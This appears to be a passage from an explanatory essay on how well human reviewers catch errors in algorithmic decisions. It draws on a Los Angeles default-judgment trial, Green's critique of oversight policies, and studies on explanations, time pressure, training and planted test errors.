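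A 2026 trial shows that designers can make errors easier to catch. Los Angeles courts handle up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, in which the creditor usually wins because the debtor never responded. Court attorneys have about four minutes for each request. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 granted judgments and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and 10 percent were for too much money.

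The team then had 66 law students review such cases and gave half of the students an AI assistant that quoted and linked to the relevant page of the file. The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average legal requirement and about a quarter faster. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, though they accepted some that unassisted students had avoided. They slightly outperformed the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant.

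### Whether weak review is worse than none

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argues that people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies are harmful because putting a human formally in charge gives agencies a false sense of security when they adopt faulty or controversial tools, and lets agencies and their vendors avoid responsibility for the results.

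Green would move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show that its form of oversight works, and the public could review the case. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, reached a similar conclusion about the EU's AI Act, arguing that nobody should rely on oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

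The argument for imperfect review is that the alternatives may be no better. An agency that removes a weak reviewer but keeps the software may do more damage. Michigan's fraud findings, for example, were wrong about twice as often when no official took part. An agency that removes the software instead goes back to relying on unaided staff, who let through defective judgments in Los Angeles.

An agency can also choose which kinds of mistakes its reviewers can make. If they see only refusals, as with the Canadian veterans' tool, they will sometimes overpay people but never take a benefit from someone who was due to receive it.

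Review can also limit the harm when software breaks down. If a faulty update made half of 1,000 recommendations wrong, the reviewer from the opening example would correct 150 errors and add 25, a net reduction of 125. When the software is working normally, that reviewer adds a net 15 errors per 1,000 recommendations. Breakdowns would have to affect more than about 11 percent of cases, a high share, for the corrections alone to outweigh those added errors. Review is much more useful if the reviewer can report a pattern and get the software switched off, because one report then protects everyone who comes later.

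These are good reasons to keep a reviewer who misses most errors, but Green is right that an agency should have to measure what its reviewers do. Agencies can't easily argue that testing is impractical, because the Los Angeles trial took four hours of each student's time and cost about $6,600 in gift cards, plus dinner.

### What helps people notice errors

Of the conditions that may help reviewers catch errors, access to information independent of the score has the strongest evidence. The Allegheny workers could hear the call and open the county's records, which still held the correct data when the score was calculated from incorrect data.

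Explanations do little to help reviewers catch errors unless they help them check the facts. They made no difference to the Dutch police, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they can even increase trust in wrong recommendations. The Los Angeles assistant, by contrast, led users to the evidence itself. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried a different approach with 48 people making mock parole decisions, displaying the AI's possible ethnic bias beside each recommendation. Participants showed less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone. But the display added only a little, so most of the improvement may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had deliberately balanced.

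Reviewers also need enough time to use the information, though none of these experiments varied time alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier findings that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. Reviewers need more time when an answer is harder to check, so a single minimum for all cases would make little sense.

Training probably helps, but experience is not a reliable substitute. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than beginners, while years of service made little difference among the Los Angeles caseworkers. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a recruiting study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention. The Allegheny workers had learned to decide without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after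 the score was introduced would do as well. Agencies could preserve this skill by having staff regularly decide some cases unaided.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases in which the software is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it does not hurt their careers. An agency could also plant such errors in the daily workload and remove them before they affected anyone. None of these experiments shows that planted errors keep people alert, but the agency could use them to measure how many errors reviewers catch. If a team caught 30 out of 100, its true rate would probably lie between about 21 and 40 percent. The agency would also have to plant recommendations known to be right, because a team that rejected everything would catch every error.

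### From the laboratory to combat and courts

Much of the research on overseeing AI uses artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Many experiments also include far more errors than a good system would make. The radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 30 percent of the later cases, but people who see only one error in a thousand cases may stop looking for errors.

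The aircraft experiment is a limited guide to combat. Its time limits were realistic, given how fast Maven can process targets. But the cadets were safe and rested, no commander was waiting for an answer, and the easier images showed them everything they needed. An experiment closer to the Minab strike, where the database entry looked correct, would test whether officers look for evidence that is not on the screen.

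The default-judgment trial comes closest to real court work because it used real files and questions with checkable answers, such as whether a debt was too old to collect. A bail decision has no such answer to check it against. Laboratory findings that people defer to algorithms may not apply to judges, since *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges frequently override algorithms in the field. Even the Los Angeles trial differed from court work, because the students had ten minutes per case and a checklist, while court attorneys have four minutes but much more practice. The court could find out whether the extra time and checklist matter more than practice by repeating the trial with its own attorneys at their usual pace.
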